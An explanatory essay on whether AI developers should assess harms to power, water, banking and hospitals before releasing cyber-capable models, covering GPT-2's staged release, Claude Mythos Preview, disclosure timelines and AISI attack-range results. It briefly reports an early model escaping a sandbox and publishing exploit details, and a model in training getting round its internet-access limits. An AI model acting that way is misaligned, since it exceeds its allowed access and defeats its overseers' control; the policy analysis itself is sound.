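# Should AI Developers Deal with Risks to Critical Infrastructure before They Release a Model?

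## What is being released, and what is critical infrastructure?

A company that trains a large AI model has to decide which outsiders may use it, and on what terms. This decision has become contentious because some of these models can now find flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them, and power, water, banking and hospitals all depend on software. Critics say developers should assess and reduce the harm such a model could do to society before they release it. Developers and some others answer that some of what safety requires becomes clear only when a model is in use. Both sides rely on a few terms that are harder to define than they seem.

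### Critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society. The United States Congress defined the term in law in 2001, shortly after the attacks of 11 September, and that definition still stands. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), it covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual" whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety.

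The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure at the federal level, divides it into 16 sectors. The list in CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* includes energy, water, financial services, health care, communications, transport, dams, nuclear plants, food and emergency services. It also includes information technology and "commercial facilities", such as stadiums. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, August 2026) reports on a call to add the AI industry to the list.

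A list this broad is little help in judging how bad a given failure would be. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, by which time it included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear plants. A later, stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, and officials put only 88 of those in the top tier. So a warning that a model threatens "critical infrastructure" could concern one small clinic or a whole region's grid, which call for very different amounts of caution.

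Private companies own much of this infrastructure and pay to protect it, and their customers suffer when it fails. Most of those customers have no dealings with AI developers. Downstream harm is harm that reaches such people through what others do with a model or through what the model does itself.

Failures also spread from one sector to another. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, gives an example that begins with the loss of a microwave radio network. The power company can no longer monitor its equipment, a large generator goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance brings down the grid over a wide area. Refineries, water treatment plants and pipelines that need electricity then stop.

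### Office IT and operational technology

Infrastructure operators run two kinds of computer. Office IT handles information such as email, invoices, patient records and account balances. Operational technology, or OT, runs physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop. In a waterworks, a sensor measures the chlorine in the water and sends the reading to a controller, a small dedicated computer. The controller compares the reading with a target that engineers have set and sends a command to a valve or pump, which changes the dose. The sensor then measures again. Someone who can alter the target, the reading or the command can change how much chlorine is in the tap water.

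NIST lists differences between the two that bear directly on how fast an operator can respond to a newly found flaw:

| | Office IT | Operational technology |
|---|---|---|
| First concern | Confidentiality and integrity of data | Human safety, then the physical process |
| Restarting a machine | Usually acceptable | Often unacceptable, because the process runs continuously |
| Software updates | Prompt, often automatic | Only after thorough testing; outages need days or weeks of planning |
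| Typical lifetime | 3 to 5 years | 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer |

Many OT systems also lack encryption, error logs or even passwords, and some have too little memory to add them. Older controllers were partly protected by their isolation, since they ran on specialised hardware with their own protocols and had no link to the outside. Operators have since connected them to office networks and replaced proprietary parts with standard operating systems and internet protocols. This saves money and allows remote maintenance, but it also means that a flaw in ordinary software can affect a power station. Banks and hospitals depend so heavily on records and payments that an attacker can do grave harm without touching a controller.

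### Flaws, exploits and patches

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do something its makers did not intend. An exploit is code or a sequence of inputs that takes advantage of the mistake. Finding a flaw and building an exploit are separate skills, and building an exploit has usually been the rarer skill. A patch is the corrected code, and it protects only the machines whose owners have installed it.

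A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in firewalls and many other systems. The flaw had been there for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Once the maker issues a patch, a zero-day becomes an N-day, which is publicly known but still exploitable on every machine without the update. N-days are dangerous in their own way, because an attacker can learn from the patch where the old code was wrong.

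Anyone who finds a flaw therefore has to choose whom to tell, and when. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the maker privately, then publishes once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. In Anthropic's version, human experts check the most serious findings before the company reports them, and details become public no later than 135 days (90 plus 45) after the report. Until then, Carlini and colleagues publish only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the finding but will let them prove later that they had it.

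A limit of 135 days is generous for a web browser that updates itself overnight. But a plant that must test the patch, wait for the vendor and schedule an outage could still be open to attack when the details of the flaw become public.

### Release as a range

A developer can release a model in steps, each of which widens access and leaves the developer less able to reverse course.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can still undo |
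|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The company's own staff and systems | It can switch the model off, but cannot reverse damage already done |
| Restricted release | Selected outside users, often defenders | It can end a user's access, but not the user's knowledge of a flaw or copy of an exploit |
| Public access through an app or programming interface | Anyone who meets the terms of service | It can close accounts, tighten filters or withdraw the model; users keep what they already obtained |
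| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Almost nothing: it can stop offering the files, but copies go on working |

Release begins when someone outside the company gets access, which is the second row of the table. A programming interface lets other companies' software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it without the developer's knowledge.

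The developer can apply safeguards at every level of release up to and including public access: refusals, filters, monitoring and checks on who holds an account. It loses control of these safeguards if it releases the weights openly, because users can retrain the model to behave differently.

Access also varies within these steps. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expanded a programme for security professionals into three tiers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), those who qualify get the company's most capable models with fewer of the filters that block cyber work.

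Restricting a model to internal use does not contain every risk either. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes a case from Anthropic's own documentation in which an early version of a model escaped a sandbox (a sealed test environment), reached the internet, and posted details of its exploit on public websites. A rule that applies only at release would come too late to prevent this kind of event.

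### GPT-2: a staged release in 2019

The first well-known case of a developer holding back a language model was GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It was concerned that people would use the model's text for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which later accounts attribute to OpenAI. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

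OpenAI knew that others could rebuild GPT-2, but it hoped that delaying the larger versions would give researchers time to discuss the consequences. In May it named this approach staged release, meaning that a family of models is released gradually and the effects are examined after each stage. The public got the smallest model, with 124 million parameters, in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. Selected partners studied the larger versions before the public had them. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

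OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, including its weights, in November. In an earlier survey by Cornell University, one of OpenAI's partners, readers had rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. The full release therefore seemed to pose little marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. But another partner, the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their cause. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

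Opinion was divided at the time. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the fast.ai site, made a case for publishing the model, though its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have done so. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that research could continue sustainably only if researchers considered how others might misuse their models. The engineer Chip Huyen, whom The Decoder quotes, thought a staged release was of little use because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might be valuable as a precedent.

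Nine months without observed misuse can't settle the argument, because GPT-2 may have been harmless, the delay may have worked, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. Most developers moved on anyway to a different practice, which is to test a model, add safeguards and then release it.

### Claude Mythos Preview: April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, attributes this decision largely to the model's skill in cybersecurity. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review meant to make sure that it would not damage the company's internal systems. Outside the company, Anthropic gave access to selected partners that build or maintain important software, for defensive work only, under an initiative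 called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The larger change was in its ability to exploit flaws. Carlini and colleagues had two models try to turn since-patched flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete exploit by morning. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later named this ability as a primary reason for avoiding a general release.

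Anthropic did not set out to train these skills. According to Carlini and colleagues, they emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also make the model better at writing patches. If that is right, a developer cannot easily keep the useful abilities without these skills, and it has to test for abilities it never intended to build.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld the details, and its researchers acknowledged that this made some claims hard to verify. Experts hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, separately found a step up over earlier models in a field that was already improving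 quickly.

Anthropic pointed to the software behind banking systems, medical records, logistics networks and power grids, and warned that the consequences for "economies, public safety, and national security" could be severe. But the flaws it described in detail were in general-purpose software, such as operating systems and a video library, and none was in an industrial controller. They show that the model could break software that infrastructure partly relies on, but not that it could cut off the electricity.

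Anthropic reasoned that other developers would soon have comparable models and that some might release them with less care. If that happened before the owners of important software had repaired it, attackers could gain an advantage in the short term. Anthropic therefore concluded that defenders needed a head start, a period in which they had the capability and attackers did not. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did from fuzzers, which feed a program random input until it crashes and which attackers also used at first. Anthropic still aimed to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

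In a footnote, Anthropic added that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risk, did not require it to hold the model back. OpenAI had also held a model back by choice in 2019. Both companies consulted outsiders but made the final decision themselves, which leaves open who should bear the burden of proof before release, and for which harms.

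## What is the case for dealing with the harms before release?

Critics argue that a developer should not be free to decide for itself whether to release a model that could help someone cut off other people's water, power or money. Their argument has four premises:

1. Releasing the model adds to the risk of serious harm to critical infrastructure, beyond what people could already do without it.
2. The developer can foresee this harm before release.
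3. The time that waiting buys is long enough for someone to make the harm less likely or less severe.
4. Waiting costs less than the harm it averts.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. Even if a model is dangerous and its developer knows it, a delay achieves nothing unless someone makes repairs in the meantime. The developer can improve its safeguards while it waits, but much of the repair work falls to people outside the company, since the makers of the flawed software have to write the patches and the operators of a waterworks have to install them. Later sections test the premises against experiments, real attacks and the events that followed the Mythos announcement.

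### Three demands

People who accept the argument disagree about what it requires. The mildest demand is that developers assess a model's likely harm and publish the results before deciding for themselves whether to release it. Anthropic published such an assessment in its system card for Mythos Preview, although it was keeping that model from the public. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and Kevin Frazier come close to this position. According to Lawfare, they have proposed a voluntary "kick the tires" scheme built around the US government's AI testing centre. The Commerce Department already runs voluntary tests before release, and Insurance Journal (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to take part.

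A stricter demand is that developers release a model only once its risk is below a stated limit. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for "earnest consideration" of a system in which a regulator must approve the most capable models, known as frontier models. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the White House's top economic adviser, said that the administration was studying an order under which models would reach the public "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA [Food and Drug Administration] drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The weaker order that followed in June set up a voluntary evaluation, and its text disclaims any licensing regime (Cato Institute, 2026).

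OpenAI applies its own limit. In September it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because, the company's head of safety systems said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes her on a trade-off between staying within authorisation and "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Supporters of approval want someone else to set the bar, because a company that sets its own can weigh such trade-offs as it likes.

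The most demanding critics say that developers should not release, or even build, such models until society is prepared. The campaign group PauseAI took this view in *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet*, published in the week of the Mythos announcement. It wants developers to pause the next generation of models until governments have rules in place and researchers have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human interests. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed 20-year prison terms for people who develop superintelligence, and that a Democratic congresswoman wants to ban it. Both proposals concern a future technology more than the models now on sale.

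Some people inside the companies have similar doubts. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Some think the companies should stop training new models, while others would keep the most capable ones for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the sandbox escape described earlier supports this. People who worry about the model's own behaviour therefore have reason to object to building it as well as releasing it.

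### PauseAI's criticism of Mythos

PauseAI accuses Anthropic of having "created the threat" and then wanting credit for managing it. It sees Project Glasswing as damage control that protects the products of a few technology and finance companies and leaves everyone else without that protection. No regulator had approved any of this, and no public body had voted on it. PauseAI also warns that the owners of many industrial control systems and other old equipment may never patch them.

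If that last point is right, nobody will ever patch some of the equipment, and waiting six months won't make it any safer. That supports PauseAI's demand that developers not build the model, but it weakens the case for merely delaying, which assumes that others can use the time to reduce the harm.

In the comments beneath the article, one reader draws a comparison with a locksmith who makes a master key to every front door and then offers to change the locks. Another defends Glasswing, arguing that OpenAI or another competitor would have built an equally capable model within months.

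PauseAI wrote that Mythos "would pose a credible risk of civilisational catastrophe" if Anthropic released it openly. Two months later, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic described the model as similar in capability to Mythos Preview, and the US government ordered restrictions on it within days, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. No catastrophe on that scale has followed, but this only weakly tests the warning, because PauseAI was writing about an open release and Anthropic kept the weights.

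### Why other people have a claim on the decision

Unlike a company that buys access to a model, a patient whose hospital loses its records hasn't accepted any terms and doesn't expect to gain anything. In *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi complains that AI companies test their products on the public without asking. Third parties can also bear costs when no attack takes place. Bank of America, for example, brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026).

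No developer could get the consent of everyone who drinks tap water, and a delay also affects people without their consent if it leaves a flaw unrepaired for longer. The complaint about consent is more convincing as a demand for representation. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, point out that Anthropic consulted 12 large technology and finance companies and 40 other organisations, but no labour union, civil society group or AI accountability organisation. They call the warning "laudable" and accept that one could see Mythos as a technical problem that needs a technical response. But they object that the companies consulted stand to profit from AI, and that nobody in the consultation had the job of speaking for the public.

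Scorah and Petras run an alliance of accountability groups, so they stand to gain if such groups get a larger role. They also write about subjects well beyond infrastructure, including elections, jobs and neglected languages. A union could not have helped to repair a web browser, but hospital staff and water engineers know which failures they could work around and which would kill people. A developer needs this knowledge to judge the harm.

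The harm may also be permanent, since people can die in a blackout even if engineers later restore power. An open release of a model's weights is irreversible too, which favours waiting when the facts are unclear. A developer that waits can still publish the weights later. This argument is weaker for a model offered through an app, because the developer can shut off access.

Critics add that attackers move faster than the owners of infrastructure. In a post quoted in NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week*, the cybersecurity expert Nicole Perlroth puts the average time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, which means that attackers use a flaw, on average, a week before a fix exists. A plant that needs weeks to plan a shutdown before it can install the fix stays exposed even longer.

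The average covers only the flaws that attackers use. CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026) cites Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck, who counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 and knew of attacks on 1,363 of them, about 1.4%. Most flaws are therefore never attacked, as far as anyone knows. Installing patches faster doesn't help when attackers use a flaw before a patch exists. Defenders have to find those flaws sooner, which is a reason to give them a head start.

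Developers also have a financial incentive to release early, because they collect the revenue while others bear most of the harm. The fear that a rival will go first adds to the pressure. Several employees told Mills that they expect executives to choose profit over safety. David Robinson, who led transparency work in OpenAI's safety team, left the company and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. A Bulgarian summary, 24 Chasa's *Служител на OpenAI напусна и призова за защити като в АЕЦ*, reports that he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He describes capable colleagues who try to decide well but move from one launch to the next without enough time for caution. In one case, a model in training got round its limits on internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff, but it should also have stopped the model automatically and did not.

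Both companies can point to decisions that went against their commercial interests. OpenAI shelved a finished model, and Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the early training of a recent one to improve security. But a conflict of interest exists whenever the people who estimate a risk also gain from a low estimate, even if they are not reckless, and the usual remedy is an outside check.

### The precautionary principle

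These grounds resemble the precautionary principle, an older idea from environmental policy that society should act against a serious threat before scientists have proved it. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, shows that versions of the principle differ widely. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, shifts the burden of proof to whoever proposes the activity. The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whom Sunstein cites, describes an even stricter version, which would prohibit any activity that might do substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it presents "no appreciable risk".

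Sunstein calls the weak versions of the precautionary principle "unobjectionable and important". People buy smoke alarms, for example, without proof that their house will burn. He objects to the strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this rule gives no guidance. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against taking risks forbids every option.

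For a model like Mythos, the strong principle forbids both releasing the model and withholding it. Releasing it might help an attacker shut down a hospital, and withholding it from the hospital's software suppliers might leave in place a flaw that an attacker later finds by other means. The developer could give the model to the suppliers alone, but they would then issue many patches in a hurry, and a bad patch can also shut down a hospital.

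Rushed patching was probably a major factor when four major US systems failed within six days in November 2026, experts and officials told CNA. Lichtenberg (2026) reported the failures in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, and Perlroth lists the systems as Microsoft's services, air traffic, banking and an internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA). One of CNA's sources explained that emergency patches now reach core systems within hours, often without the full cycle of tests.

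Of these outages, officials have publicly tied only the NSA's to AI, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). The agency was patching a flaw that people had found with heavy AI assistance. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug unrelated to security. Still, the NSA case shows that a precaution can cause the kind of failure it was meant to prevent.

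Sunstein's objection defeats a rule that counts only the risks of release, but not one that compares them with the risks of delay. The Rio wording gives priority to serious and irreversible damage, so it can guide a developer whose options differ in this respect. Publishing the weights permanently and waiting a month while defenders work both carry risks, but that does not make the risks equal.

He also explains why the strong principle appeals to people even though it can't guide them. They notice dangers that come easily to mind, and they feel losses more keenly than gains they never receive. A city without power is easier to picture than an attack that never happened because a defender had used a good model to repair the flaw.

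Sunstein suggests that, under the weak principle, the response should grow with the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. On this scale, proof that a model can write working exploits is ample reason to assess it and publish the results. A regulator would need stronger evidence to keep the model off the market, and a government would need still stronger evidence to ban anyone from building one.

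### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018), and that by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. One reason, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that people and institutions have by then arranged their affairs around the technology, and those with an interest in it resist control.

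The second half of the dilemma supports early action. The first half is a problem for the critics, who need the developer to foresee the harm. For attacks on software, though, this is less difficult than it was for most of the technologies Collingridge had in mind, because the developer can measure what a model is able to do before releasing it. The developer still has to guess at the social consequences. Anthropic could count the exploits that Mythos Preview wrote before any outsider used the model, but it could not know how many people would misuse the model or how quickly the owners of power stations would respond.

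Collingridge offered an answer to the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his answer. He thought that experience with similar decisions may be enough to avoid the biggest mistakes, even when nobody knows much about the new technology. He also advised decision-makers to keep several options open, prefer choices they can correct quickly and cheaply, and avoid any decision they cannot take in small steps.

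By this standard, open release is the worst choice and restricted release does well. Gradual public release would also do well. OpenAI already claims to practise it under the name iterative deployment, a phrase Mizrahi calls "utterly empty as a safety measure". Collingridge also required that the groups involved share power, each with a veto, but developers rarely mention this condition. A company that takes small steps but decides on each of them alone has followed only part of his advice. Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for never explaining how to identify the people a decision will affect or how to give them influence. Scorah and Petras faced the same problem when they asked who should have been involved.

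### The comparison with drug approval

Hassett's remark about the FDA draws on a comparison that critics of AI companies have made for years. Mizrahi imagines a drug company announcing that the best way to deal with a medicine's known dangers is to release it gradually and let people get used to it, which nobody would accept. A drug company must test its product in several phases on volunteers who have agreed to the risk, and it may sell the drug only after making a case for its safety and effectiveness. After approval, further trials check for long-term effects in a larger population. Mizrahi wants AI companies to meet the same burden of proof and run similar trials.

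The burden of proof in drug approval also makes sense for AI, because it is reasonable to ask for evidence from the seller, who knows the product best and profits from it. Drug-style trials are poorly suited to AI, for reasons that go beyond the remark in AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that "AI models are not drugs". A drug acts mainly on the person who takes it, so a trial can reveal its dangers through their effects on volunteers. A model that helps an attacker harms people other than its user, and a thousand honest volunteers could use it for a year without revealing what a hostile government would do with it.

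Another difference is that attackers study a model's safeguards and adapt to them, whereas a drug's side effects stay roughly as common after approval as they were in the trial. The harm at issue is also rare. If a release had a one in a hundred chance of causing a serious outage, a trial would almost certainly finish without one, and the regulator would have learned little. Finally, a doctor prescribes a drug for a stated condition, whereas a general model has no list of uses to check. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, so an official body can judge software, but those products do medical work that a regulator can test them for.

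The Cato Institute objects that a government with the power to approve models could use that power to punish companies it dislikes. The danger is greater for a product that generates speech than for a pill. *Certified Safe* itself warns against haste and lists several reforms to pursue before requiring approval for frontier models.

Robinson prefers a different comparison, to a nuclear power station or busy airport. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". The nuclear comparison fits infrastructure better in one respect, because a nuclear accident is rare and hurts people who live nearby, whether or not they buy the electricity. Plant operators assume that each barrier will sometimes fail and put another behind it, rather than waiting for a trial to reveal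 the accident rate.

### The negligence test

None of these comparisons shows how much waiting is worth. American courts face a similar question when they decide whether someone took enough care, and the best-known way to frame it comes from a judge's opinion in a case about a barge.

In January 1944 a tug's crew in New York Harbor cast off a mooring line, and several barges drifted away. One of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore the day before and nobody noticed the leak. She sank with her cargo of flour. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the loss it would cause (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). The owner is at fault for leaving out a precaution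 if B is less than P times L. The court decided that the barge should have had someone aboard during working hours.

The same calculation applies to a model release. Suppose, using invented figures, that a delay costs $300 million and that the model could contribute to an outage that would cost society $50 billion. Without the delay, the chance of this outage is 2%.

| Chance of the outage after the delay | Expected loss that the delay averts | Is the delay worth 300 million dollars? |
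|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% of 50 billion = 500 million | Yes, by 200 million |
| 1.4% | 0.6% of 50 billion = 300 million | It breaks even |
| 1.8% | 0.2% of 50 billion = 100 million | No, it loses 200 million |

The total expected loss without a delay is 2% of 50 billion dollars, or a billion dollars. A delay should be credited only with the part of that loss it prevents. Comparing its cost with the whole billion would always favor waiting, because a billion dollars is more than the delay costs in every row of the table. Hand made the same distinction between the total loss and the preventable part. The court reduced the owner's compensation for the sinking, which an attendant could have prevented, but not for the collision, because an attendant could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose.

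A larger possible loss makes waiting easier to justify. If the outage would cost 500 billion dollars, a delay would pay for itself by lowering the chance of it from 2% to just under 1.94%. But a worse possible disaster strengthens the case for a delay only if the delay would reduce the risk.

Besides reducing the developer's sales, waiting keeps defenders from using the model to repair flaws and deprives users of its other benefits. The calculation also leaves out how the gains and losses are divided. In the first row, society gains 200 million dollars overall, but the developer loses its share of the 300 million and may gain nothing in return, so a company that considers only its own finances would release the model immediately. The test also doesn't account for the fact that people often pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, as they do when they buy insurance.

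How much a delay reduces the risk depends on how many owners repair their systems in the meantime and how soon attackers get a comparable model from somewhere else. Two people who agree on how harmful an outage and a delay would be can still disagree about whether to wait, because one expects waiting to halve the risk and the other expects it to make almost no difference.

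## How could a released model disrupt power, water, banking or hospitals?

The value of delaying a release depends partly on how much the release would add to the danger. Someone who wants to cut off a city's water has to get into the utility's network, move from the office computers to the ones that run the pumps, work out which settings matter, and get past the staff and equipment meant to prevent accidents. A model could help a lot with some of these steps and hardly at all with others.

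*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes two kinds of help that a model can give an attacker. It uses "uplift" for a model assisting a human attacker and "autonomy" for a model carrying out the whole attack itself. Uplift makes more people capable of an attack, while autonomy lets one person run many attacks at once.

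Since the attacker has to succeed at every stage, modest help at several of them can make a large difference. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker has a one in five chance at each of four stages. The overall chance of success is then 0.16%. A model that doubles the chance at one stage raises this to 0.32%, but one that doubles it at all four raises it sixteenfold, to about 2.6%. An attacker who could try 100 similar utilities with little effort would then expect to succeed at two or three. But even perfect help with three stages leaves the overall chance at one in five if the model can't help with the fourth.

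### Flaws in shared software

Banks, hospitals and utilities run many of the same operating systems, browsers and network devices as everyone else, so a single flaw can expose thousands of them. One such flaw may be all an attacker needs to stop a bank or hospital. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) puts the cost of the WannaCry attack, which hit Britain's National Health Service, at £92 million.

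Models have quickly improved at finding and exploiting flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets them "capture the flag" tasks, in which they must break into a small test system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeds 73% of the time.

AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the horizon at this reliability doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026, a rate of nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks,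 which would each take an expert 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt, so AISI needs harder tasks to find the model's limit.

These tasks test one skill at a time on self-contained systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. Safeguards may have prevented misuse, or attackers may have been slow to adopt the model, but an attacker also needs more than an exploit.

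Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed 226 sources on advanced AI and critical infrastructure for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They conclude that models help with surveying a target, writing deceptive emails and parts of exploit development. The attacker still has to get access to the target, check that the exploit works and judge what to do next. They found stronger evidence for models assisting people than for models breaking into infrastructure independently. Their literature search ended in January 2026, before Mythos, so the review may understate what the newest models can do.

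### Why operators patch slowly

Operators patch operational technology slowly partly because they have to test each update and wait for a planned outage. Thapa and colleagues add that operators depend on suppliers who control parts of the system and reveal little about them, often have an incomplete view of what their own equipment is doing, and have few opportunities to test anything. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, notes that many operators are short of staff and money, and that testing or upgrading a system can itself interrupt an essential service. Industrial equipment may also react badly to unexpected network traffic, so even scanning for machines that need a patch carries some risk.

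Suppose a plant can install patches only during one shutdown a year. Anthropic allows 135 days before it publishes a flaw, so if the software's maker uses 90 of them, the plant has 45 left. The chance that its shutdown falls in that period is 45/365, or about 12%. About seven in eight such plants would still be running the old code when the details became public. A patch that arrived at a random time would wait six months on average, long enough for the time horizon to more than double if AISI's February trend continued, though AISI warns that the trend is not a forecast.

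Operators could make good use of a head start even without installing patches. The security company Forescout recommends that they switch off services a controller doesn't need and restrict who can connect to it remotely. These measures also give some protection against flaws that nobody has found yet, and most of them are quicker to put in place than a new controller.

Models can also help defenders, for example by sorting alerts and deciding which flaws matter most. But Thapa and colleagues point out that a defender has to check that a model's suggestion won't disturb a running plant, while an attacker can just try it.

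### From the office network to the controllers

Most large operators separate office IT from OT with barriers such as firewalls that let only a few kinds of traffic through. An intruder who has tricked an office worker into revealing a password still has to find a connection that leads past these barriers, perhaps one that engineers use for remote maintenance. This takes many steps, and until recently models were bad at such long tasks. The models that Liu and colleagues tested, all available by the end of January 2026, consistently failed tasks that required planning over many steps.

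AISI's results soon overtook that finding. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the two cyber ranges AISI uses, which are simulated networks where experts have planted weaknesses. "The Last Ones" represents a company's office network, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. "Cooling Tower" represents an industrial control system, and the attack takes 7 steps.

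| Model | Office network (32 steps) | Industrial control (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Finished none of 10 attempts; 16 steps on average | Did not finish |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Finished 3 of 10; 22 steps on average | Did not finish |
| Mythos Preview, later version, May 2026 | Finished 6 of 10 | Finished 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 | No result reported |

In April, Mythos Preview got stuck on the office IT part of the Cooling Tower range, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model later became the first to finish the range, which shows that an assessment can go out of date even before the developer announces anything new.

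An attacker with a larger budget also gets further with the same model, because they can pay for more computing power. AISI let the models process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) in each attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven earlier models, found that each tenfold increase in computing power led to roughly the same number of additional completed steps.

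Neither range had active defenders or defensive software. The models started with access to the network and were not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. In July AISI still listed these as limitations of its ranges, though it plans to add defences.

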